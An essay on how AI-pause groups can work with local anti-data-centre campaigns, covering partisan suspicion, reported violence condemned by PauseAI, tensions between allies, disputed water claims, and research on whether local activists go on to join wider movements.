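Humans First still faced suspicion after choosing a side. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets disowned the group and critics accused it of being a fake grassroots group aligned with the left. The critics pointed to liberals with anti-Trump signs at its protests. In Charles Town, West Virginia, Steidler counted 12 to 15 protesters at most. One briefly chanted "No GOP data centers" and another wore a shirt for a Democratic candidate. A spokesman for Humans First replied that winning converts had been part of Trump's movement from the beginning.

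A national group that opens its events to everyone will have trouble controlling which party people associate it with. Local meetings may be safer for a pause group, because people there can judge it by who turns up and what they say. Leaving its name off the posters might also help, but that would mean hiding its involvement.

### Violence by others

Pause groups and data-centre opponents can also damage each other's reputations. On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Transformer, the 20-year-old whom police arrested had written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

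*Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* lists the San Francisco attack and the shots at the Indianapolis councillor's house as violence linked to hostility towards data centres, but gives no evidence that the San Francisco suspect cared about data centres. Most readers won't distinguish fear of AI from hostility to data centres either. The more closely pause groups work with local campaigns, the more easily critics can blame residents for an attack by someone afraid of extinction, or blame PauseAI for an attack by someone angry about a data centre.

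Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI will publicly cut ties with anyone who advocates violence and refuse to work with them. That rule covers known allies, but a campaign can't screen everyone who posts on its open server. It also needs leaders who watch their own language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when podcast clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

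Transformer argues that political organising may make violence less likely because it gives angry people something else to do, and notes that decades of climate activism haven't led to many attacks on oil executives. This is plausible, but one movement's record is weak evidence about another's, and few climate campaigners have warned that a handful of companies might kill everyone within years. A pause group at a hearing would do well to have a peaceful task ready for anyone it alarms.

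### Allies who feel used

On the day of the protest, Spaziani learned from a journalist that Kremer had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Some progressives had already emailed Spaziani with concerns about Humans First's politics. She told Transformer that her focus was on the data centre, so Kremer's role doesn't seem to have bothered her much. But it might have bothered the progressives who wrote to her, and a local organiser who has to answer for a national group she knows little about may not invite it again.

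Money can cause the same trouble. Kremer said Humans First hadn't yet repaid its loan from the Center for AI Safety, but wouldn't disclose the amount. If residents discover that a group worried about superintelligence paid for a campaign they thought was about their town, they could fairly ask what else they hadn't been told. Pause campaigners can feel used as well. After the London march with Pull the Plug, one of them, Phil Hazelden, complained that it "didn't particularly feel like the other group was cooperating with me".

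Pause groups face a harder decision about how to respond to claims they think are wrong. Almost two-thirds of the speakers at Howell Township mentioned water, which Understanding AI considers a greatly exaggerated problem. An organiser who corrected them all would be arguing with most of the speakers. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* says such corrections do campaigners more harm than good, because people hear that the uneducated public has got it wrong again. Masley thinks AI safety groups should never encourage a claim they know to be misleading, since they need people to trust them about much stranger things.

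These positions are closer than they sound. Masley doesn't want to shun people who believe the water claims, and the other article still supports correcting misconceptions, as long as nobody ignores the larger complaint that companies don't care about the towns they build in. An organiser can let a neighbour's speech about water go uncorrected, answer honestly when somebody asks, and keep the claim off the group's leaflets.

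### After the project is gone

Pause campaigns may lose more recruits to local victories than to anything else. Howell Township passed a six-month moratorium in November 2025, and the developer later withdrew its plan. Understanding AI warns that activists who stop a data centre in their own neighbourhood may not stay involved in larger questions about AI. Campaigners against data centres have the same worry. At the AI Now Institute's August 2026 workshop, *You Passed a Data Center Moratorium; Now What?!*, which was about turning temporary bans into lasting protections, local organisers described what they had done.

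People who join a local campaign over a single grievance can come to support a wider cause. *Transforming the Boundaries of Collective Identity* (2003), by John Drury, Steve Reicher and Clifford Stott, uses observation and interviews with participants to study the 1990s campaign against a link road to the M11 motorway in north-east London. Some residents had joined only to protect a local green. After police cleared them and activists from elsewhere off the green, these residents began to see themselves as part of a much larger struggle. Their views changed mainly because of how the authorities had treated them, an experience that a pause group can't recreate at an information evening. But residents who feel that their council has ignored or deceived them may have already begun to change in the same way.

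In *How Collective Action Produces Psychological Change and How That Change Endures over Time* (2018), Sara Vestergren, Drury and Eva Hammar Chiriac looked at whether such changes last. They interviewed people who had tried to stop a limestone quarry on the Swedish island of Gotland. Participants described new political views and habits that went well beyond the quarry, and staying in contact with others from the campaign helped them maintain these.

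Neither study shows what share of local campaigners changed in this way. Both examined unusually intense conflicts, and people whom a campaign changed are probably more willing to talk about it than those it didn't change. Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to avoid this problem in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012) by choosing 20 American communities where somebody had proposed a risky energy project, whether or not anyone had protested. They found much less opposition than studies of famous campaigns would suggest. They also found that fights against separate natural gas terminals grew into regional campaigns in some parts of the country but not others.

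The Swedish study suggests that pause groups should worry less about what residents believe when they win than about whether they keep seeing each other. When a data-centre group stops meeting, its members lose friendships that might have led them to join something else. A pause group that has already been to a few of its meetings can invite everyone to another meeting within a week or two of the win. A stranger who tries to recruit them six months later would have to get to know each of them from scratch.
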